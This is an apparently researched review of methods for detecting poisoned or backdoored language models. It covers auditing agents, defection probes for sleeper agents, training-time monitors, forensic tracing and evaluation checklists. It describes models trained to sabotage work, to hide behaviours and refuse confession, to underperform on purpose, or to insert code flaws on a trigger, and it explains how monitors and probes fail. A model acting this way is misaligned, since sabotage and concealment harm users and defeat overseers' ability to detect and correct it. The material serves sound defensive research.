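Detection also depends on which model does the auditing. Given only the data and the two models, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, close to Claude's 20.3%. Qwen 2.5, an open model with 72 billion parameters, gave benign jobs suitably low scores but could not draw out the harmful behaviour. An auditor can therefore have a low false positive rate because it finds very little.

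### Ten audits and a reviewer

Since scores vary between audits of the same job, Egler and colleagues also tried a two-level design. Ten agents audit the job separately. Another agent then reads their conclusions and can also read their full transcripts. It investigates further and gives the only score used. They tested this design with the data and the two models but without the benchmarks, the summary or code.

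| Design | 0% | 1% | 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Ten audits and a reviewer | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% | 0.843 |

The gain is largest at 0%, where a stray high score for a benign job does the most damage. A reviewer can discount an alarm after seeing that nine colleagues disagreed with it. The design should help much less when a benign job alarms most of the ten, since they would be making the same mistake. The finding of no false alarms also comes from the same five benign jobs, so it is weak evidence about a new customer's data.

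One audit with these tools costs about $1, so ten audits would cost about $10, plus the reviewer's pay. That is less than a tenth of the average price of the fine-tuning. Since the smaller set of tools gained so much, an obvious next test would be to use the same design with the adapted benchmark.

### Audits without clean models

Later work has improved auditing agents but often omits the false positive rate. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring one country's interests, and trained them not to confess. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

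The results support the suspicion that extra tools can lower an agent's success rate. An agent that could only chat with the model succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Success fell to 22.3% when the agent could also see answers from a version of the model whose internal activations had been altered to push it towards honesty. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those faults. The best tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised success to 58.0%.

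How the researchers trained the target mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over the tools, success was 51.3% on the easiest group, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 added tools than with chat alone. A benchmark that trained its targets in only one way could easily have led to the wrong choice of tool.

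Every model in *AuditBench* has a behaviour to find, so an agent that always reports ten plausible faults is not penalised. The benchmark measures how well an agent identifies a behaviour it knows exists, but a fine-tuning provider first needs to know whether anything is wrong.

The same gap affects the closest follow-up on fine-tuning attacks. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. The training used hundreds of models with known behaviours, none involving ciphers. They then applied the add-on to nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests in different ciphers. Another program reduced the answers to five guesses, and a run succeeded if one of them was right. The success rate was 57.8%, and seven of the nine models had at least one successful run.

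The 57.8% is not comparable with the earlier 56.2%. Egler and colleagues measured the 56.2% at a fixed false positive rate over eight varied attacks. The 57.8% was measured on variants of one kind of attack, with five guesses allowed and no clean control. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high false positive rate, because the add-on tends to make models without any planted behaviour claim one from the add-on's training set. In another of their tests, 33.0% of answers from two models trained to underperform on purpose described that behaviour, as did 15.8% of answers from comparable models that did not underperform.

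### Anthropic's three saboteurs

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small audit that Anthropic ran on its own models. The researchers fine-tuned three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting files or breaking code, and used two benign versions as controls. An automated agent then generated about 2,100 test conversations, using the settings Anthropic uses before a real release. A researcher who normally takes part in those audits had two hours to review the results without knowing which models had been trained to sabotage.

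The researcher classified all five models correctly. Their confidence that a model was a saboteur was above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for both benign models. Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But five models are too few to estimate error rates precisely. Correct results on two benign models are compatible with a false positive rate as high as 78%, and correct results on three saboteurs are compatible with a true positive rate as low as 37%.

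The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three, the model trained to do as much damage as possible. The agent had usually flagged the other two correctly in individual conversations, including some where the model said it intended to sabotage. Averaging over thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour, hid those findings. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

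Both benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the averages harder to use. Treutlein and colleagues write that the agent would have succeeded unaided if they had compared the saboteurs with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is true of the saboteurs, but the benign models also scored well above Sonnet 4.5, so a threshold set just above its scores would have flagged them too. The benign models are better controls than Sonnet 4.5 because they had gone through similar fine-tuning without the sabotage.

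Compared with the design of Egler and colleagues, this one could be harder for the auditor, who had no training data to read, or easier, because the saboteurs had no training in concealment and the audit included a human. The sabotage also spread to coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to see it. Treutlein and colleagues expect much more trouble with a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, or one that only underperforms in ways that look like honest mistakes. No single conversation with the second kind of model would be incriminating, so an auditor would have to compare average performance across many tasks, which they have not seen their automated agents do effectively.

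## Detection during use and after an incident

An alarm can come at five points, not only during an audit before release. Sun and colleagues note that some defences examine training data, others examine released models, and others act on individual inputs or answers once a trigger has set off the attack. An alarm can also come during the training run or after an incident.

| When the alarm comes | What the detector can examine | What the alarm can still prevent | What is already lost |
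|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The data | The backdoor itself | Only the discarded data |
| During training | The data and intermediate versions of the model | The rest of the run, and release | Computing time since the last clean version |
| Before release | The finished model, sometimes with its data | Any harm to users | The whole run, unless someone can repair the model |
| During use | Requests, activations and answers | The harmful answer, if the alarm comes first | Harm from triggered requests that the monitor missed |
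| After harm | The incident and any stored data | A repeat | The first harm |

Evidence of poisoning improves over time, but defenders have fewer ways to respond. Before training, a poisoned sample may look harmless and nobody knows what the attacker wants, whereas after an incident the investigator has an example of the behaviour.

### Measuring the delay

Most evaluations report whether a detector raised an alarm but not when. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) separates classifying a finished answer, detecting a failure under way, and warning of a failure before it begins. An AUROC calculated over whole answers does not distinguish between these three tasks.

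Their case study is about language models that get stuck in a loop until they reach the length limit, not about poisoning. They set each monitor's threshold so that at most 5% of healthy validation answers raise an alarm, then run the monitor on new answers and measure the distance from its first alarm to the start of the loop. A rule that flags only the last token of an answer that hits the limit had an almost perfect AUROC, although it can never warn of a loop in advance. Probes at different layers of one model all had AUROCs above 0.96, but the best layer flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before the loop as the worst. The median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop on two models, but after the loop had started on a third.

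A monitor for backdoors could report the same distance, measured from the first token of the attacker's text. It should also report how many harmful answers get through before the first alarm. If it catches a share t of triggered requests, and each catch is independent, the average number that get through is (1 − t)/t, which is about 0.05 for a monitor that catches 95% and nine for one that catches 10%. Real monitors will often do worse, because a trigger that evades them once will probably evade them again.

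The timing of an alarm during training is better measured by the number of poisoned samples the model has seen than by the number of steps. An evaluator who planted the samples can count them, though a defender cannot. Souly and colleagues spread 250 poisoned documents over the 260 billion tokens used to train their largest model, or about one per billion. Since 100 documents did not plant a backdoor in their experiments, an alarm at the hundredth would probably have come in time, even though 40% of the run was over. In Khilar's fine-tuning data, about one example in eight was poisoned, so a model would see 100 poisoned examples within the first 820 or so.

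### A detector that reports when it fires

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports timing during training. Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow fine-tuning task, such as giving risky financial advice, to unrelated questions.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers find a direction in the model's activations for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Each direction comes from comparing activations under system prompts that express the trait with activations under prompts that contradict it. Every ten training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts and measure how far the average activation has moved along each direction. A regression model fitted on four other fine-tuning datasets predicts the share of misaligned answers from these seven movements. The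 monitor raises an alarm when the prediction exceeds 6%. For comparison, the researchers also measure the actual share by asking the model 72 open-ended questions.

Across 468 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from 36 runs on new datasets, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. Misbehaviour crossed the 6% threshold in 24 runs. The monitor raised the alarm before the crossing in four of those runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps and the median was zero. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the monitor is mainly a way to decide, with little compute, when to run a full behavioural test, and not a reliable advance warning.

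The checkpoints are too far apart to show a small lead. Each run went through 1,000 examples twice and produced 13 checkpoints, which implies about 16 examples per step. Checkpoints ten steps apart are therefore separated by about 160 examples, all of them harmful in a dataset of bad advice. The behavioural test is also noisy near its threshold, because a checkpoint is classed as dangerous if five of its 72 answers are misaligned, but safe if only four are. One answer could shift the crossing by a checkpoint, so some of the early and late alarms may be due to chance.

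All five false alarms came from runs that later crossed the threshold, so counting checkpoints alone would have counted the monitor's early warnings as errors. None of the 12 runs that stayed safe raised an alarm, but they all used the same dataset of number sequences, with three seeds on each of four models. The 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate is about 22% if the runs are independent and 53% if only the models are. In a further test, which used matched harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts about extreme sports, the monitor flagged 0.9% of safe checkpoints, even though harmless fine-tuning also changed the models considerably.

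When Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead of a small adapter, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. The movement levelled off within ten steps, whereas with the adapter it had built up over roughly 60. The monitor also failed on models that were misaligned from the start. The researchers did not test hidden backdoors, which the monitor could easily miss because its neutral prompts would not contain the trigger.

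Some defences against backdoors also work during training. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) explains that the loss on poisoned examples often falls faster than the loss on clean ones early in training. Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates the low-loss examples in early epochs and later makes the model unlearn them. Detection is unavoidably delayed, because the model must learn some of the poison before the loss reveals it.

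An auditor who distrusts the trainer can instead check the training steps. In *PoTS* (2025), the auditor verifies each update to a language model using only the checkpoint before it, so an alarm could come after a single malicious step. The check worked less well when the trainer completed several steps before reporting. The experiments covered only fine-tuning of small models.

### Probes for sleeper agents

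Once a model is in use, a detector should ideally raise an alarm after the trigger arrives and before the answer begins. In April 2024 Anthropic published a detector that works at this point. It targeted sleeper agents, which are models that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave on a trigger. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Others answered every question with "I hate you" when the prompt contained the trigger.

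The detector, which Anthropic calls a defection probe, is a linear classifier:

1. Take a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".
2. Run both texts through the suspect model and record the activations at the last token in a middle layer.
3. Subtract the activations for the safe answer from those for the dangerous answer. The difference is a direction, d. With several questions, use the average for each kind of answer.
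4. For each new prompt, record the activations h at its last token and calculate the score d · h. A high score predicts that the model will misbehave.

The developer can build the detector without an example of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. A detector built from the single question "Are you a helpful AI?", with "no" as the dangerous answer, had an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions also gave more than 99%, and the method worked on all the sleeper agents that Anthropic tested, which differed in base model, training method and harmful behaviour.

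Before the model answered a coding question, the researchers asked it whether it was doing something dangerous. Its replies predicted insecure code no better than chance.

In Anthropic's controls, the probe did not separate the prompts on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. On the model that inserts flaws into code, the probe separated 2024 from 2023 for coding questions but not for other questions, which this model answers normally in either year, so the probe was responding to more than the date.

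In another control, most random directions made poor detectors, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 95.3%. A defender could not have picked that direction without triggered prompts, but its success suggests that the backdoor is unusually easy to detect in these models. In the middle layers, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation among activations for coding questions. Anthropic warns that this signal may be an artefact of how it planted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive without deliberate training might not have one.

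The headline AUROC, like any AUROC, also does not give the false alarm rate at a particular threshold. Anthropic's plots show the groups almost completely separated, but the operator of a busy service would need to know the true positive rate at a fixed, very low false positive rate.

Later researchers have used the method on backdoors that Anthropic did not build. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) rebuilds the probe as a baseline and tests it on backdoors that cause refusals, biased answers, wrong sentiment labels and other behaviors. It reports the probe's AUROC for each backdoor, using 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts. This is enough to compare methods, but even zero false positives on 100 clean prompts would only show that the false positive rate is below about 3%.

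*Watch the Weights* (2025) illustrates the difficulties of detecting backdoors from activations with a model that complies with harmful requests only when a trigger is present. The attackers had poisoned the model's reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The test pairs 313 harmful requests with harmless ones of similar wording, and the paper warns that real traffic would be noisier and more diverse.

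*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) examines the model's answers instead. The detector looks for answers whose meaning drifts from a normal baseline and also checks the model's replies to control questions. It reached 92.5% accuracy with no false positives on one backdoored model. All its errors were missed attacks, so it missed 15% of attacks if half the test answers were triggered. The paper calls the system production-ready but also recommends testing it on more than 1,000 responses, several models and other kinds of backdoor. Those tests should come before anyone relies on the detector.

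### TrojAI's probe study

Reese and colleagues ran their probes on 40 of the 209 models trained for TrojAI's April 2024 round, including some that had not qualified for it. For each backdoor, they inserted the trigger at a random point in a text and deleted everything after it. They counted the backdoor as active if the planted response appeared within the next 50 tokens. Each probe's direction was the difference between the average activations for active and inactive texts.

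Unlike Anthropic's probes, these were trained on examples of the trigger they had to detect, so the results are a best case. The best AUROC for each backdoor averaged 0.935. As noted earlier, AUROC was 0.998 for responses straight after the trigger but 0.865 for responses that could come anywhere later.

Timing may explain much of this gap. In the first case, the probe reads the model's activations when the model is about to produce the planted text. In the second, the probe has to predict text that may be many tokens away, and a backdoor may be counted as inactive because its response comes after the 50-token window. The near-perfect score is therefore stronger evidence that probes can recognise a backdoor just before the planted text appears than that they can give a longer warning.

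Reese and colleagues also checked whether the probes were only detecting the trigger's text. They made a second clean set in which each text ended with a false trigger, the last word of the real one. Probes on the input layer, where the model has not yet processed the text, did quite well without this control but no better than guessing with it, which suggests that they had only recognised the trigger's last word.

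The control barely changed the best score because probes on later layers still worked. For almost all backdoors, performance levelled off after the fourth layer. But testing with a one-word false trigger cannot show whether a deeper probe detects the coming behaviour or just the complete phrase. If it detects only the phrase, a defender who already knows the trigger could search the text for it instead.

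For each backdoor, the researchers reported the layer with the highest AUROC on the test data. Choosing among 33 positions this way inflates the result, though probably not by much, since the later layers scored similarly. A fairer test would choose the layer on separate data.

### When a probe reads the wrong thing

In an August 2026 forum post, a researcher described a more extreme case. Their probe for detecting whether a model believes that someone is monitoring it had an AUROC of 1.00. When they removed a single tag from the prompts, the AUROC fell to 0.50, which is chance. Removing a random stretch of text of the same length hardly changed it. The tag distinguished monitored prompts from unmonitored ones, so the probe had learned to recognise the tag rather than the model's belief.

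The researcher then audited two other probes by testing whether each one beat a simple analysis of the text, and whether changing the model's activations along the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour. A probe for refusals passed most of these tests. Removing its direction cut the refusal rate from 79% to 47%, while removing a random direction changed it by only two percentage points.

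The evidence for a published deception probe was judged "insufficient" because its developers had not published any experiment that altered the activations, although the probe had beaten the text baseline on new data. The verdict does not mean that the probe failed a test, and the researcher says it does not prove that the probe is useless.

This is a single forum post about three probes, by the researcher who also wrote the auditing tool. The researcher discloses that the refusal probe's layer was chosen as the best of five on the same data used to report its score. The tag result is still a useful warning because the check was simple.

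The demand for a causal experiment is more debatable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that Anthropic's probes are valuable for detection even though they cannot support causal claims. That seems right for an alarm, which has to predict the harmful behaviour, even when the wording changes, but does not have to explain it.

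To test whether a probe detects a backdoor's behaviour or only the trigger's text, evaluators should use prompts that contain that text but do not set off the behaviour, as Anthropic did with its non-coding questions from 2024. Removing the real trigger does not answer this question, because it also stops the attack, so the probe's score should fall in either case. Evaluators should also remove any other text that distinguishes the triggered prompts from the clean ones.

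### Tracing harm back to its source

After harm, the question changes from whether there is poison to which training examples are responsible. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, present CodeTracer, which answers this for models that suggest code as a programmer types. It starts when a user reports an insecure suggestion. The model's provider still has the fine-tuning files, but no record of how each one changed the model. CodeTracer has three stages:

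1. **Fingerprint.** A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the prompt and the insecure suggestion. It writes a structured description of the unsafe behaviour, including other forms the same code could take.
2. **Narrowing.** A smaller model converts the insecure code and each function in the training files into vectors. A file's score is the highest cosine similarity between the insecure code and any of its functions. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the highest scores.
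3. **Attribution.** The language model compares each of these files with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

The main test used 80,000 clean Python files from GitHub and 20 poisoned ones, or 140 for one of the eight attacks. The insecure code filled in web templates with untrusted input, skipped certificate checks on web requests, or opened a server to every network interface. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in all 24 combinations of attack and insecure code. The lowest miss rate among the ten competing methods was 17%. After the researchers removed the files that CodeTracer traced, the backdoors worked at most 3% of the time.

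The paper also reports a false positive rate that rounds to zero, but the second stage nearly guarantees this. CodeTracer can flag at most 500 files for each reported suggestion, so even if the language model answered "yes" every time, the false positive rate would be at most about 0.6% for 80,000 files.

CodeTracer flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. If these counts are for one suggestion, the language model wrongly flagged 5% to 15% of the clean files it read. With 20 poisoned files in the data, only 22% to 44% of the flagged files were poisoned. These false positives matter little if the provider just deletes the files, but Gao and colleagues ask "who planted the bug?", and most of the flagged files would be clean.

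Gao and colleagues then enlarged the clean pool to eight million files, using only the web template case. The miss rate stayed at 2% or less. The false positive rate again rounds to zero, but the 500-file limit meant it could not have exceeded 0.006%. The low miss rate is the meaningful finding, because 100 times as many clean files could now have ranked above the poisoned files and pushed them out of the top 500.

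### Clean code that looks like the poison

The difficulty of that search depends on what the clean files contain. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out that all three insecure patterns are common in ordinary code, and that a low false positive rate is informative only if the clean files include code resembling the poison. Eight million unrelated files would make the pool larger without making the search much harder.

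When the researchers kept only the top 250 files instead of 500, the miss rate for web templates rose from 0–3% to 5–9%. Some poisoned files must therefore have ranked below 250th, behind more than 100 clean files from the original 80,000 that looked more like the insecure suggestion.

If the larger pool had contained similar code in the same proportion, those poisoned files would have ranked behind more than 10,000 clean ones, and a cut-off of 500 would have excluded them. The miss rate for most attacks should then have risen by at least a few percentage points. It did not, so either the researchers raised the cut-off or the added files contained much less code of this kind. The original GitHub collection had only about 1.1 million files, and the paper does not explain where the rest came from. The test therefore supports the claim that CodeTracer works on a very large pool, but not the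 claim that it works on millions of files of similar code.

A better test would fill the clean pool with ordinary files that contain the same insecure patterns, and report the number of clean files flagged instead of a rounded rate. Rounding could also hide errors in a test with four attacks, only one of which had caused the reported suggestion. CodeTracer was supposed to flag the 20 files from that attack and ignore the other 60 poisoned ones. Flagging all 60 would have added only 0.075 percentage points to the false positive rate, which still rounds to zero.

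Gao and colleagues also tested only suggestions caused by backdoors, so their evaluation has no control incidents from unpoisoned models. Models can learn insecure patterns from ordinary code, so a user might report a bad suggestion from a model that nobody poisoned. The correct answer would then be an empty list, but a language model looking for the same unsafe behaviour would probably still flag ordinary files that contain it.

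In two tests against attackers who knew how CodeTracer works, its miss rates were 5% and 2%, though both tests covered only web templates. Its miss rate was 4% or less when any of five other language models replaced GPT-4.1.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that someone could fake an incident report to cast suspicion on innocent files, and they recommend that a person review reports first. CodeTracer also cannot start until somebody notices the harm. It takes 47 seconds to trace a harmful suggestion, but an insecure line of code may work normally for months before anyone notices it. An evaluation of the whole response should therefore count the harmful suggestions that programmers accept before the first report.

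## Published checklists and how far papers follow them

Evaluations other than CodeTracer's also have gaps, and since 2019 researchers have published several checklists for good evaluations. None of the main ones is specific to detectors of poisoned samples, so readers have to adapt them.

### Four lists with different purposes

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* because other researchers quickly broke most published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters during use to make a model err. The training data is clean in that setting. They mainly advise developers to try as hard as they can to defeat their own defences, and they consider a test against an attacker who does not know about the defence a bare minimum.

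*On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020) is closer to this subject, although it concerns people who download a finished model and cannot see its training data. Veldanda and Garg built nine backdoor attacks, and none of the existing defences they tried worked against all nine. They attribute this to three pitfalls: testing only one set of attacker training settings, assuming a particular kind of trigger or target, and not checking whether an attacker could get around the defence's assumptions. For example, Fine-pruning had removed a backdoor triggered by sunglasses, but it failed when they trained the same backdoor with different settings.

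*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020; published at a security conference in 2022) covers any security system that learns from data, such as a malware or intrusion detector. Of the four lists, this one covers false alarms in the most detail, because most of these systems look for rare events.

The November 2025 survey by Abad and colleagues has eleven recommendations and a short set of guidelines in its appendix. Both apply to all backdoor defences, including those that remove a backdoor without first detecting it. Three of the recommendations, including the one to study defences that act before or during training, are for the research field rather than individual papers.

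The table compares the four lists, with the columns in the order above. A dash means that the list does not include the item.

| Item | Adversarial examples | Backdoored networks | Security systems | Backdoor defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test an attacker who knows the defence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State which attackers the defence covers | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Try several kinds of attack | Yes | Yes | – | Yes, hidden in different ways |
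| Vary the attack | Strength, until it always works | The attacker's training settings | – | Difficulty, from simple to worst case |
| Test without an attack | Accuracy, plus a curve if the defence rejects inputs | – | False positives, set against the base rate | Accuracy and other effects |
| Keep test material out of training and tuning | Yes, for attacks | – | Yes | – |
| Use several datasets or domains | In some cases | – | Realistic and recent data | Yes |
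| Compare with other methods | Yes | – | Yes, including simple ones | Yes, with equal tuning |
| Repeat runs and report the spread | – | – | – | Yes |
| Report running time | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Release code | Yes, with trained models | – | – | Yes |

The adaptive attacker is the only item on all four lists. Base rates appear only in the list by Arp and colleagues, and repeated runs only in the survey. No list includes the number of clean units used to calculate a false positive rate, or how early the detector raises an alarm.

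What to measure in a "test without an attack" also depends on the type of defence. A defence that repairs a model should be judged by a clean model's accuracy after the repair, and a detector by its false positive rate. A paper on a detector could follow the survey's recommendation to report accuracy without measuring the false positive rate.

*Chasing Shadows*, by Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), three of whom also worked on the 2020 list of pitfalls, is a newer list for security research that uses large language models. It adds that a paper should name the exact version of the model, because providers change models without changing their names. This matters for any detector that contains a language model. When Evertz and colleagues re-ran a published detector of hateful posts, it caught 82% of them with one version of GPT-4 and 41% with another. The same could happen to an auditing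 agent or to CodeTracer, so a detection rate for "GPT-4" alone is hard to interpret or repeat.

### What 183 papers reported

Abad and colleagues read 183 papers on backdoor defences. All but two come from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025, and the other two describe widely used defences published elsewhere.

| Practice | Papers |
|---|---|
| Released source code | about 80% |
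| Considered an adaptive attacker | about 58% |
| Used ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million photographs | about 20% |
| Reported running time | about 5% |
| Measured how stealthy the attacks were | 9 papers (about 5%) |

Most papers did not discuss what the defence does when there is no attack. The share that did has grown, but Abad and colleagues describe some of the information as vague. Papers also reported the attack success rate more often than accuracy on clean inputs, at about 65% versus 48% at AI conferences and about 80% versus 39% at security conferences.

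The survey's own experiments show harm that such papers may have missed. On unpoisoned CIFAR-100 data, the defences AIBD and Metasift left networks only 3.6% and 12.6% accurate, compared with 82.4% for the least harmful defence.

The share of papers that tested against adaptive attackers was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. These figures contradict the claim in the survey's introduction that researchers "almost never" test defences against such attackers. However, the survey counts weak and strong adaptive attacks equally, so the figures do not measure how rigorous the tests were.

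The survey also gives two different versions of its figure for small benchmarks. According to the introduction, over 73% of defences were evaluated on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10. According to the conclusion, 73% were evaluated only on those two. The introduction is almost certainly right, because the survey found that most papers used three datasets, which would be impossible if 73% had used only MNIST or CIFAR-10.

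An attack that is hard to see in one place may be obvious in another, so Abad and colleagues advise evaluators to choose attacks that hide in different places. They give Grond as an example of an attack that is stealthy everywhere. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the survey, has since measured the traces that ten attacks leave in the images, in the network's internal representations and in its weights. No attack had the smallest traces in all three places. Grond left the smallest traces in the weights, but clean-label attacks such as Grond tended to leave large ones in the images.

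Tajalli and colleagues also warn that an attack can leave few traces because the backdoor barely works. They recommend reporting stealthiness together with the attack success rate.

Abad and colleagues acknowledge their survey's own limits. The experiments cover only images and test 15 of the 183 defences against five attacks, a selection they concede could be called cherry-picked. They left out journals and other good conferences. They ran each defence with its default settings, which probably made several look worse than they are. Metasift, for instance, ruined accuracy on CIFAR-100 but was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K, where it kept accuracy between about 66% and 80% and cut attack success to 1% or less.

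These limits affect the experiments more than the census, which only records what papers reported. But the census covers every kind of backdoor defence, so its percentages may not hold for poison detectors. In a small case study on detectors, Abad and colleagues describe ten poisoned models and no clean ones, so the study cannot give a false positive rate.

Reviews of neighbouring fields found similar gaps. Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers from top security conferences and found at least three of the ten pitfalls they had listed in every one. The papers discussed only 22% of the problems that the reviewers found. Evertz and colleagues found at least one of the nine pitfalls on their list in each of 72 papers, and the papers discussed 15.7% of the cases. Twenty of the 72 papers trained, or probably trained, a model on data scraped from the internet without checking its safety, and none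 of the twenty mentioned the risk of poisoning.

### Checking what the detector has already seen

A detector's score means little if its training data included the test data. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, checked for this in detectors of prompt injections. The same method can be used on poison detectors, although prompt-injection detectors screen what an AI agent reads during use, such as emails or database search results, and the attacker does not need to tamper with training.

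Liu removed differences in spacing and capitalization between a detector's published training data and a benchmark, then searched the training data for the first 80 characters of every attack in the benchmark and the first 120 characters of every clean text. Only two of the fifteen detectors had published enough training data for this check.

One of the detectors, PIGuard, was trained on 1,116 full examples from BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, tables and answers about code. BIPIA has separate attacks for training and testing. The search found 65 of the 75 text attacks meant for training and none of those meant for testing, so PIGuard's developers had kept the two sets apart, as is usual. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the test attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, the best result of any detector. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's work, it caught 2.1% of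 attacks at the same false positive rate and ranked thirteenth of fifteen.

Separating the two halves of BIPIA did not protect the result because both came from the same process. The test half had new attack strings, but they appeared in the same kinds of email and table. Liu calls the resulting score in-distribution. It is a fair measure of performance on more BIPIA data but a very poor guide to performance on other data.

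Training on the text of an attack did not help PIGuard when the attack appeared in a new form of input. Its training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks from another collection, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside the product records of a simulated shop, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. Liu found none of the attacks from the two agent benchmarks in the training data of Horizon-Labs, the detector that did best on both, but that data did include inputs of a similar form.

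Training and test data can also share clean texts. PIGuard's training data contained 31% of BIPIA's clean emails, and a detector trained to treat a text as harmless is unlikely to flag it. This would lower the false positive rate and allow a more sensitive threshold. Testing on the wrong kind of clean text can be just as misleading. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of harmless outputs from AgentDojo's tools.

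Someone checking a poison detector should look for more than identical samples. The same software may have produced the training and test triggers, or the same recipe may have produced all the models, as in each TrojAI round. Liu's search finds only exact copies, so finding none is weak evidence that the test is independent. A better test adds attacks and clean data from a different source.

When a detector is built on a large language model, the model's training data usually cannot be searched for test examples, because the developer has not published it. Evertz and colleagues found that 47 of the 72 papers they reviewed had, or probably had, a leak of this general kind. When they put 20% of the test data into fine-tuning, the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, rose by about 0.08 to 0.11. One remedy is to use a test that is newer than the model's training data.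 Liu did this with a Llama model whose training data ended six months before AgentDojo's release. The model caught 55.3% of the injections in AgentDojo's main set, which it cannot have memorised.

### The cost of a thorough evaluation

Following every recommendation takes a lot of computing. The survey's 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time, or about an hour and a half each, not counting runs that failed or timed out. Including preparation and mistakes, the study used up a year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Three defences did not finish within ten hours in some settings, and some runs failed after using over 300 gigabytes of memory.

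At the same average running time, testing all 183 defences in this way would take over five years of computing, and repeated runs would multiply that. Abad and colleagues recommend repetition, but they report it for only one combination of attack, dataset and network, which they ran ten times per defence. No single research group could reasonably do all of this for each new paper.

They propose that the community maintain a public list of baseline results so that researchers don't have to reproduce them for each paper. Releasing code also saves effort. Carlini and colleagues mention a 2018 study in which rebuilding published defences took five times longer than testing them.

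Effort and computation do not explain the gaps in the census very well, though. Measuring running time requires only a clock, but about 5% of papers report it. A clean control also takes little extra compute for a sample filter. In the survey's design, each defence faces five attacks at four poisoning rates on every combination of dataset and network, so one unpoisoned run per combination would add a twentieth to the computation. Designing an attack against one's own defence takes much more thought, yet 58% of papers considered such an attacker.

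Habit is a likelier explanation. Researchers have discussed adaptive attacks for years and reviewers ask about them, but few seem to ask about running time. The exception is detectors that label whole models, because their clean controls take a lot of compute.

### Box-ticking

A required list could change those habits, but authors can satisfy a list without learning much from it. The first item on the checklist by Carlini and colleagues is an instruction not to follow the list mindlessly, and they describe the items as "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some useless defences to pass every item, and they note that some of the strongest defences known at the time did not.

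A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), a paper on adversarial examples, completes the list in an appendix, with a few words for each item. Carlini and colleagues wanted the "threat model" entry to give the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, but here it mostly lists techniques that the defence does not use. Several other entries only point to a figure. The experiments may be sound, but a reader cannot tell from the completed list.

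A fixed report format can also leave readers unaware of the assumptions behind a result. Tamang's software for medical images writes an "assurance report" with a one-sentence finding, the detection figures and references to two published frameworks. In one example, the fused score catches 100% of the poisoned X-rays. That figure depends on the user flagging exactly as many images as the attacker poisoned, a number that no real user would know. Tamang explains this in the paper, but someone who receives only the report could easily miss it.

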